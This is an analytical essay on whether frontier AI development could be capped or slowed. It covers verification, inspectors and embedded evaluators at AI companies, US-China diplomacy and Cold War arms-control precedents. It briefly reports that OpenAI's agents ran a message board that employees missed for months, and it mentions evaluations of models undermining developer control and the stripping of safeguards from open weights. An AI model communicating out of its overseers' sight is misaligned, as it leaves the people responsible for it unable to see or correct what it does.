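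Both sides also need to agree on the red line. This is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a nuclear test is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and nobody knows which model would be decisive. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need clearer red lines, drawn well before the dangerous point. A published cap could help, because a training run above a set size is easier to recognise than a "bid for dominance". But crossing an earlier line poses less danger, which makes the threat of an attack less believable.

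Even a successful attack might only delay development. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme with far more staff and money. A state that lost a data centre would still have its researchers, probably copies of its models, and a stronger reason to hide its next project.

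### Models that are already public

Nobody can recall an open-weight model because copies are easy to keep and run. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up a little over four terabytes, so a copy fits on one large hard drive. It runs on about five servers with eight H200s each. Its owner can use it without an internet connection, so its developer, Moonshot, can neither see what the owner does nor switch the model off. A website that hosts the weights can delete them, but not the copies people have already made. Owners can also train away any safeguards the model had.

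A cap on new training can still prevent the release of models stronger than those already in circulation. K3 failed to exploit any of the Chrome flaws in the government tests, but a stronger open model might succeed. If no developer could publish one for a year, software makers would have that year to find and fix such flaws before anyone could download a model able to exploit them. The cap would have to cover Chinese developers too, because they publish the strongest open models, although Anthropic thinks they are beginning to keep their best ones private.

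The cap would also have to limit further training of models that are already public. Someone who starts from K3 can skip pretraining and spend all their computing power on reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of capability to an existing model. If the cap counted only models trained from scratch, a developer could build what amounts to a new generation without breaking the cap, and might need fewer chips.

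## Would a secret breach be discovered in time?

Export controls, sanctions and threats can restrain a developer that secretly breaks a cap only after someone discovers the breach. An agreement can survive some cheating if discovery and response together take less time than the cheater needs to gain an irreversible advantage.

The size of that advantage depends on who is racing. The leading American companies overtook one another within weeks in the autumn of 2026, so a three-month lead among them would be unusual but probably reversible. Between states, a similar lead might let one side break into the other's networks and keep it from catching up. A secret project could also produce a system that its own developer can't control, in which case the lead would hardly matter.

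### A breach found after four months

Suppose two equally advanced developers agree to work at half their normal pace, and one secretly carries on at full speed. The other finds out after four months and needs two more to return to full speed itself. By then the cheater has made six months of normal progress and the honest developer three, which gives the cheater a three-month lead. The cheater keeps that lead if the only response is for both to race again. For cheating to bring no advantage, the response would have to include a penalty, such as cutting off the cheater's supply of chips.

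AI-run research shortens the time available to discover a breach. The table shows what the cheater gains if AI agents speed up its work while the honest developer stays at half the normal pace.

| Cheater's pace | Lead gained in six months | Time needed to gain a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 months | 12 months |
| Twice normal | 9 months | 4 months |
| Four times normal | 21 months | Under 2 months |

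If a six-month lead were irreversible, the agreement would survive the first case with six months to spare. In the second, the cheater would reach that lead just as the honest developer discovered the breach. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier pace and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A cap that keeps new models out of AI research therefore becomes more tempting to break as those models improve, because only the cheater gets the speed-up from using them.

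The time available to discover a breach also depends on who starts ahead. A cheater that begins six months behind needs an extra four months to catch up at twice the normal pace. China would therefore have less time to discover an American breach than the United States would have to discover a Chinese one, and might reasonably ask for stricter checks.

The honest side can respond to a breach faster if everyone agrees on the response beforehand, for example that all parties may speed up as soon as a chosen inspector reports one. But if the response is automatic, a single false accusation could end the agreement. If inspectors had a 2% chance each month of wrongly accusing any given one of five companies, the chance of at least one false accusation within a year would be about 70%.

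### What inspectors can check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how rival states could check compliance with rules on large AI projects. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer's declared computing follows the rules and that the developer has no large undeclared computing projects. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | What it can reveal | Ready today? | What the developer has to expose |
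|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Yes | Little about its models |
| Satellite images and power use | Large data centres and how hard they are running | Yes | Little |
| Company logs and inspections | Which jobs ran and which models helped | Yes, if inspectors get in | Almost everything |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Work missing from the records | Yes | Whatever staff may discuss |
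| Sensors and network taps attached to chips | Whether declared work matches actual use | No | Less, if the analysis is confidential |
| Security features inside chips | Which code and models a chip ran | Only in part | Less, if the analysis is confidential |

A power meter can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers. Inspectors would need to tell these uses apart to enforce the AI Futures Project's minimum share of computing for customers.

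Sensors could help in two steps. The developer first declares all the work its chips have done, and a small cluster of computers that both sides trust repeats a sample of it to see whether the results match. Inspectors then add up the declared work and compare the total with the electricity the chips used. If the chips used far more than the declared work required, the declaration is incomplete. Neither side has to show its models to the other's staff if the trusted cluster is secure.

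Engineers have yet to build or test much of this equipment. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research advances considerably, a determined state could get around the methods based on chips and sensors. Their paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. If 200 employees know, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given month, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance drops to 18%, and the average wait for a report rises to five or six months. Automation could therefore leave fewer people to reveal a secret project, while also speeding it up.

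Combining detection methods helps find a breach sooner. A single method with a 10% chance of finding a breach each month takes ten months on average. Six independent methods, each with the same chance, take about two months. Baker and colleagues recommend several layers of checks partly so that one layer can make up for another's failure. The methods are less independent in practice, because a government that shuts out inspectors can probably silence its whistleblowers too.

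### Inspectors inside every company

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments don't need to wait for new hardware. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to code, internal messages and records of computing jobs. They would question staff and use AI agents to search the records for possible violations. Outside the companies, they would compare chipmakers' sales records with the computing each side declared, then check satellite images and electricity use as a precaution.

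Anthropic is much less hopeful because it considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos. The chips and data that a run requires have many other uses, and Anthropic doubts there is time to build a verification system like the one behind the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which it says took decades. Inspections themselves may not take that long to set up. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in December 1987, and their inspectors were at work by July 1988. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, and the two countries had by then spent almost two decades negotiating arms limits.

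AI Frontiers makes a strong case that if a company lets inspectors in and they can read its job records, they should notice a frontier training run, because it takes a lot of chips for a long time. Smaller projects are harder to spot. Inspectors who relied on OpenAI's existing monitoring would probably have missed its agents' message board, as the company's own employees did for months.

A secret breach would be harder to discover in time if it used undeclared chips. Smugglers may have taken about a million restricted Nvidia chips to China, and sales records don't show where they are. Around 24,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in four months, so inspectors who had lost track of even 3% of a million such chips couldn't rule out a run of that size. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory onwards, and these would make up most of the total within two years,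 but the older chips would be a problem until then.

The need to protect company secrets may be a bigger obstacle to inspection than technology. AI Frontiers argues that states can already spy on companies so easily that inspectors would learn little extra. The AI Futures Project also considers the companies' security weak, but a rival allowed to read all of a company's code would still learn more than it does from occasional theft. The United States would have more to lose because it is ahead. Whole-lab inspection therefore looks easier to introduce under a national cap, with American inspectors in American companies, than between the United States and China.

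### Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

A modest version of such inspections began in 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. METR's first big assessment there shows how much an outsider can learn about a company's pace. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

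METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. The main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

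METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic couldn't veto the report but could remove confidential information, and it said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since such information would increase spillover, but the redactions mean that rivals have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

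METR has shown that it will disagree with its host in public. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called a doubling plausible. METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Rivals would not have learned of this disagreement if METR had seen only the public version.

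OpenAI gives its assessors less freedom. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research group Transluce, describes a six-week project, starting in December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce can examine a handful of models and read their raw reasoning, but it says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

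Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will report them to the board committee that oversees safety. This restriction would be a serious weakness under a limit on successor models, because a company would most likely break the limit with a model it hadn't released.

Apollo Research, another evaluator, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the interpretability company Goodfire will study the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but points out that it falls short of Sam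 Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-like access (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). None of the four projects sets out to measure how fast OpenAI is developing new models.

### Could an assessor vouch for a slower pace?

It would be hard to confirm with METR's method that a company had halved its pace. If the estimate can range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, a fall from 1.9 to about 0.95 could easily be missed. The estimate also required a year of test scores, which is far too long if an agreement depends on discovering a breach within months.

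An assessor could answer narrower questions much faster. With access to Anthropic's job records, they could probably check within days whether the company was keeping to its 14-day wait and its delay of pretraining. An agreement that restricts particular activities is therefore easier to verify than one that sets a target for overall progress.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power among different uses. It wants outside evaluators to monitor these figures. The computing figures would directly help enforce a minimum share for customers or safety research, as long as the evaluators could see all of the company's computing power.

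GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter. If rivals learned of breaches only from these reports, they might not hear of one for three months, even if an assessor noticed it immediately. To avoid this delay, assessors would need permission to warn rivals straight away, even before the company had agreed on what to redact. A short warning needn't contain technical secrets.

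Rivals also have to believe the assessor. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of independence, but the objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement is harder to answer. An agreement could address it by treating the removal of an assessor as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors similarly treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

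METR could reassure Anthropic and OpenAI about each other, but OpenAI would first have to broaden METR's assignment beyond alignment and monitoring. The Chinese government would be unlikely to accept an American non-profit's word about American companies, and would probably want its own inspectors.

### Better algorithms and smaller training runs

Inspectors who count chips can miss a growing part of AI progress. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. An inspector who watched only the size of the company's training runs would therefore have missed much of that acceleration.

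Better algorithms also make small errors in measuring computing use more serious. Suppose inspectors can estimate how much computing a site with 100,000 H200s does to within 5%, which leaves the work of up to 5,000 chips unexplained. Those chips would need about 19 months to complete 10²⁶ calculations, so inspectors would have plenty of time to notice. But if algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after one year the same chips could produce an equally capable model in a little over six months, and after two years they could do it in about two months. A threshold based on computing power would have to fall at the same rate to keep covering the same models.

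A secret attempt to automate AI research would be easier to detect if it used large teams of agents, because they need a lot of computing power even if the models they train are small. But records of chip or power use can look much the same whether agents are building a successor or working for customers. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records of which models the company was running and what it had asked them to do, and those are the records companies most want to keep private.

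## Would a rival state match one country's restraint?

No government has yet ordered its AI developers to slow down and invited a rival to do the same. In 2026 the US government refused to try this, while China's called for safeguards but did not offer to slow down. The best evidence of how a rival might respond comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union several times gave up weapons or tests without a treaty.

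### What the American government wants

On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. The United States had never proposed a pause to China, so Bessent was predicting its response.

President Trump responded to the industry's calls for a slowdown five days later, telling reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026) quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president". Later that month he told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology.

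Bessent's objection would no longer apply if China verifiably paused too, but Trump's might. Although a matched slowdown would preserve the American lead Trump wants to keep, someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to slow down at all.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. So Sacks had no objection to companies holding back on their own, but nobody in the administration proposed a national limit that China could match.

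### What China wants

Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain under human control, at the White House in September (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026) and in Shenzhen in November (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). This isn't an offer to slow down, because a government that trusts its safeguards can insist on human control and still build new models as fast as its chips allow.

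According to Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026), Chinese state media described the American calls for a slowdown as a strategy to contain China. At about the same time, Trump said a slowdown would help China.

Chinese scholars had already explained some of their suspicions in June, after Anthropic said the world should have the option of a coordinated pause. In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Yao Xu and four colleagues point out that Anthropic had filed to go public three days before that statement, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion. It released two new models five days after the statement. They suspect the warning also served as an advertisement, since the figures Anthropic cited as evidence of danger were also evidence to investors of how capable its models were.

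Yao and colleagues were also suspicious of Anthropic's military ties, citing a report that the company had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help with offensive hacking. In May, eight other American companies had agreed to put advanced AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, where outsiders would find it even harder to check. They conclude that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities", and that states could use a pause agreed only by companies as a rhetorical weapon against each other.

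They don't speak for the Chinese government, but their conclusion is close to Bessent's. Goldstein makes the opposite accusation, that China's interest in safeguards is largely a way to reduce the American lead. If officials on each side believe such accusations about the other, neither country will slow down first, even if both would prefer a joint slowdown.

American policy gives China some reason to be suspicious. The rule restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips took effect on November 19, the same week as the Shenzhen talks. A Chinese official might see an offer to slow down together as an attempt to preserve a lead that the United States was already protecting in other ways.

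### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi held two rounds of talks that autumn, and neither produced a limit on the pace of development. During Xi's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, they agreed to set up a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which gives the official Chinese account, mentions no restriction on models or training. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit as a whole, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

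US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the two countries' dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

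After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Both governments could honour it fully and still build new models as fast as they can.

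The two governments can match each other's concessions when they want to. The September deal included a reciprocal tariff reduction covering $30 billion, and in the 2025 truce both suspended some of their export controls. But in these deals each could see whether the other was complying, and could restore its own tariffs or controls if not.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

In September, hours after Trump spoke at the UN, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the organization Britain as an "honest broker" for global AI standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. On November 30, he proposed that the G20 countries agree on a Manchester Compact during Britain's presidency in 2027.

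The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts must be able to check the developers' work, and AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The prime minister told MPs that the experts might work inside the companies (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

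None of the four guardrails limits how fast a company can build its next model, although the AI Security Institute had just warned Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The requirement for human control could still become a limit if the detailed standards required developers to prove they could control one model before using it to build another. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. But Britain can't make the United States and China join a pact they don't want, and it has few frontier developers of its own to restrain as an example.

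### Osgood's method

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), a way for one state to start mutual de-escalation without trusting its rival. The state first announces a small concession and explains that it wants to reduce tension. It carries out the concession on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing, and invites the rival to respond with a step of its own choosing. It continues making small concessions for a while even if there is no response. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the state does just enough to restore the balance and leaves the offer open.

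Osgood wanted each concession to be easy to check and too small to endanger the country making it, which would always keep enough weapons to retaliate. His plan differs from the conditional promises that AI companies have made because one side makes the first concession.

GRIT suits an assurance game because each completed step makes the rival more confident that it won't be cheated. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would accept each concession and give nothing back, unless it expected the concessions to stop otherwise.

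President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would hold no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. The Soviet press printed his speech in full, the Soviet government stopped jamming some Western broadcasts, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a trial of Osgood's ideas. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments the previous autumn, and both had recently completed long series of tests, so they may have been ready to stop anyway.

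### Stopping nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union was the first to announce a halt to its nuclear tests, in March 1958, and said the halt would last only if others stopped too. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. The Americans went ahead, and the Soviets resumed testing that autumn.

In August 1958, with its own series of nuclear tests nearly complete, the United States offered to stop testing for a year from October 31 if the Soviet Union did the same. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviets held two more tests in early November and then stopped. The three countries refrained from testing for nearly three years, without a treaty or inspectors.

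Each side could detect large explosions from tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles in the air. Small underground tests were harder to detect, and preparations for new tests were harder still. On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing with almost no warning. It conducted more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made.

The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but took almost eight months to resume atmospheric ones. Kennedy said in 1962 that a free society couldn't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place. The moratorium had therefore somewhat weakened the United States' ability to restart testing. But the country already had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, so even a large, secret Soviet head start didn't reverse its advantage.

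### Giving up biological weapons in 1969

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. The country gave up little, because the weapons were unpredictable, nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and defensive research could continue. Nixon's decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972.

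The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, some in military laboratories and others under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The convention did not provide for inspections, and the laboratories and fermenters could pass for those of a drug manufacturer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions, but learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

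Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and thought the Americans were just hiding their programme better. The United States had in fact stopped, but it couldn't reassure the Soviets because it hadn't given them a way to confirm this.

### The Soviet test halt of 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. He extended the halt several times, and in July 1986 he allowed American seismologists working with a non-profit to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site.

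The Reagan administration declined to join the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. It called the offer propaganda, argued that the Soviets had hurried through their own tests beforehand, and wanted to test new warheads. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the moratorium, which lasted almost 19 months, until the Soviets resumed testing in February 1987.

The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1985 delayed Soviet weapons work without winning any American restraint, though it had some influence in Washington. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for most tests, but it dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev that autumn. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another one-year halt, and Congress suspended American tests the following year. The Soviet step was much the same as in 1985, but the Cold War was over and the United States had less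 use for new warheads.

### The withdrawals of autumn 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to take comparable steps. Gorbachev did so eight days later, and together the two countries withdrew thousands of warheads.

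Bush and Gorbachev each had their own reasons for restraint. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July, so the American weapons in Europe had lost most of their targets. In August a failed coup in Moscow had raised doubts about who would control the Soviet warheads in republics that were breaking away. Gorbachev wanted those warheads back in Russia almost as much as Bush did.

No treaty bound either side, so the withdrawals were quick, but no inspectors counted the warheads. American officials later doubted that Russia had carried out everything it had promised. Any shortfall mattered less because both countries kept the long-range missiles that deterred an attack.

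### What made a rival follow

The table compares the four main cases. For 1958 it shows the American and British offer that worked.

| Step | Did the rival have its own reason to match it? | Could the rival's compliance be seen? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test halt, 1958 | Yes: fear of fallout, own tests nearly done | Mostly | Matched for almost three years |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Little | No | Signed a treaty and cheated |
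| Test halt, 1985 | No: it wanted new warheads | Mostly | Refused |
| Withdrawals, 1991 | Yes: fear of losing control of warheads | Partly | Matched in eight days |

States matched a rival's restraint when they already had a reason to stop. Reagan didn't match Soviet restraint even though it was visible, and Gorbachev matched Bush's even though he could see little of it. Visibility did affect how long cheating could last. The world knew about the Soviet test of September 1961 at once but took two decades to learn the scale of the biological weapons programme. Four cases can't prove much, and a state's reasons are easier to see once we know what it did.

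Timing also helped. The Soviet offer of March 1958 failed when the Americans were about to start testing, and the American offer succeeded when both sides had almost finished their tests. For AI, this suggests proposing a pause just after developers in both countries have completed a new generation of models, when each has less unfinished work to give up.

It's unclear whether China has a strong enough reason of its own to slow down. China is behind, so it has little to gain from a cap that preserves the current ranking. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1958, with fewer than half as many nuclear tests as the United States. It still stopped testing, but it was also the first to resume.

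Fear of losing control could give China a reason to match American restraint, as it did for Gorbachev in 1991. Xi's public statements suggest some concern, but they have not required him to give anything up. A serious incident involving a Chinese model, reported through the new channel or too large to hide, would probably do more to change China's position than an American appeal. An incident would probably also do more to change Trump's position than further warnings, since he has dismissed the ones he has heard.

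Like the Soviet biological weapons programme, secret AI development uses equipment with ordinary civilian purposes, although a large training run needs far more power and hardware than a laboratory does. If a country promised to slow down and nobody could check, its rival might reasonably disbelieve the promise, as Alibek's colleagues in the Soviet programme disbelieved the American promise to give up biological weapons.

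AI also lacks a clear equivalent of the nuclear weapons that protected the first mover in all four cases. A country could tolerate being cheated on biological weapons or short-range missiles because neither side could safely attack the other. Nuclear weapons still provide some of this protection, but perhaps not against a rival whose AI could disable them or take over its opponent's computer networks. A leading country would therefore have to rely more on its lead and on keeping each step of restraint small.

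### A first step the United States could afford

Suppose the United States announced that its companies would stop training more capable models for one month, and asked China to take a comparable step. Under the earlier catch-up formula, if 40% of Chinese progress comes from American work, one unanswered pause would cut a six-month lead to 5.4 months, and three would cut it to 4.2. The loss from one attempt looks acceptable, but the loss from a long series would not be, particularly if AI-run research makes lost time harder to recover.

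China could respond by making its own developers wait, or by letting American scientists confirm that a large training site was idle, much as Gorbachev admitted seismologists. The seismologists could tell only whether a bomb had gone off, whereas confirming that one site was idle would not show what was happening at others. Even so, China would give up training time at the known site, and its government would take a political risk for the arrangement by letting inspectors in.

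The United States would have to announce its pause beforehand, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not do in the summer. It would also have to keep its research teams together so that it could resume quickly, which Kennedy found difficult after less than three years. A month-long pause is much less likely to break up the teams.

China would probably value looser chip rules more than a pause. Loosening them would fit Osgood's advice to vary the steps, but would also speed up Chinese development and make it harder for the United States to recover its lead if the exchange failed. Without looser rules, China might find the offer unattractive. Its developers are already waiting for chips, so they would lose less than usual by agreeing to a short pause, but their government may suspect that the United States wants to make the shortage permanent.

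## Which companies and countries would have to take part?

A cap needs to cover only the developers that could otherwise reach the frontier before it ends, so it can work without every country's support. The minimum coalition is the smallest group of companies or states that would cover those developers. A short, mild cap might need only American companies, while a halt lasting decades would need nearly everyone.

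### How far behind must an outsider be?

A coalition is large enough for a cap of a given length if no developer outside it would catch up until after the cap ends. Under the earlier catch-up formula, a developer that is L months behind and gets a share s of its progress from spillover will catch up after L / ((1 − s)(1 − r)) months if the frontier moves at a fraction r of its normal pace.

Suppose the members want to work at half pace for 24 months. The table applies the test to three imaginary outsiders.

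| Outsider | Months behind | Spillover | Catches up after | Must it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 2 | 0 | 4 months | Yes |
| Chinese company | 7 | 0.4 | 23 months | Yes, narrowly |
| Developer elsewhere | 18 | 0.4 | 60 months | No |

The Chinese company would catch up about three weeks before the two-year cap ended. If it were eight months behind instead of seven, catching up would take almost 27 months, and the cap could work without it. Estimates of the American lead over China differ by far more than a month, so nobody could be confident that a two-year cap would hold without China.

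The same formula gives the distance at which a coalition can safely ignore a developer.

| Cap | Safe distance if the outsider copies nothing | Safe distance if 40% is spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Half pace for one year | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| Half pace for two years | 12 months | 7.2 months |
| Half pace for five years | 30 months | 18 months |
| Pause for two years | 24 months | 14.4 months |

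A one-year cap at half pace could therefore leave out a Chinese developer that is seven months behind. A two-year pause would have to cover that developer, as well as some that nobody considers rivals today.

Outsiders might get closer to the frontier by working together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the University of Oxford's Martin School, argues that European and other "bridge powers" could probably gather enough computing power to produce frontier models in the next few years, though keeping up as the frontier advances would take much more investment. They also have talent to draw on, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. A cap would slow the frontier's advance, making investment in keeping up more attractive.

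### Who has the computing power?

A coalition also needs to know who could train a frontier model, including companies that have never tried. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter, equivalent to five million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Most of Google's computing power came from chips it designed itself. The table gives approximate shares of the 20 million H100 equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

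| Owner | H100 equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | 5.75 million | 29% |

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the table because they own very little hardware. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* explains. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used under four million H100 equivalents, out of about 16 million in operation. Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's total, because Google also rents chips to other companies and uses some for its own products.

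Others therefore held more than half of the world's AI computing power. While the leaders waited, a new company with enough money could try to rent some of it and train a frontier model. A cap could make this harder by applying to the companies that rent out chips as well as to developers. If Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle all had to refuse training jobs that broke the cap, a newcomer would find few other places to train its model.

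The latest figures by country are less reliable. The 2025 survey of AI supercomputers put the United States' share of computing power at about three quarters, China's at 15% and everyone else's at a tenth. Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?*, which compiles other people's estimates, also gives the United States about 75% in 2026. Both figures count chips by location, but American companies also own data centres abroad, so American law could reach more than three quarters of the world's AI computing power.

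### Five possible coalitions

The table applies the two-year test to five groups, using the same imaginary outsiders.

| Coalition | Main gap | Time before an outsider catches up at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Other American companies | 4 months |
| All American developers | China | 23 months |
| The United States and its chip-supplying allies | China, with fewer chips | 70 months if China loses a quarter of its pace |
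| The United States and China | Developers elsewhere | 60 months |
| Middle powers alone | The United States and China | None, since the frontier is outside the coalition |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could reach an agreement most easily, because there are only three of them and they already compare themselves with one another. But they could ignore an American developer that doesn't copy others' work only if it were at least a year behind, and Meta and xAI are probably closer than that. A deal among the three might still be useful for a few months, as a trial or while Congress debated a law.

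A law covering all American developers would come close to meeting the two-year goal, and might meet it if China is more than seven months behind or if American companies get better at preventing copying. The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic cap could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

Allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have few frontier developers to restrain. They matter because they supply chips and the machines that make them, so they can slow an outsider that refuses to slow itself. In the example, the frontier makes half a month of progress each month and the Chinese company makes 0.8. If tighter controls cut the company's pace by a quarter, to 0.6, it would gain only a tenth of a month each month and need 70 months to catch up. If they cut its pace by 40%, to 0.48, it would fall further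 behind.

Moonshot reportedly expects to lose at least half its pace if it loses access to overseas computing, so chip controls might make China's participation unnecessary under a cap that holds developers to half pace. A full pause would still need China, because even if Moonshot slowed by 40%, it would catch up with the paused frontier in about 19 months. Chip controls also take time to work, and China would have a strong incentive to use that time to build its own chip supply.

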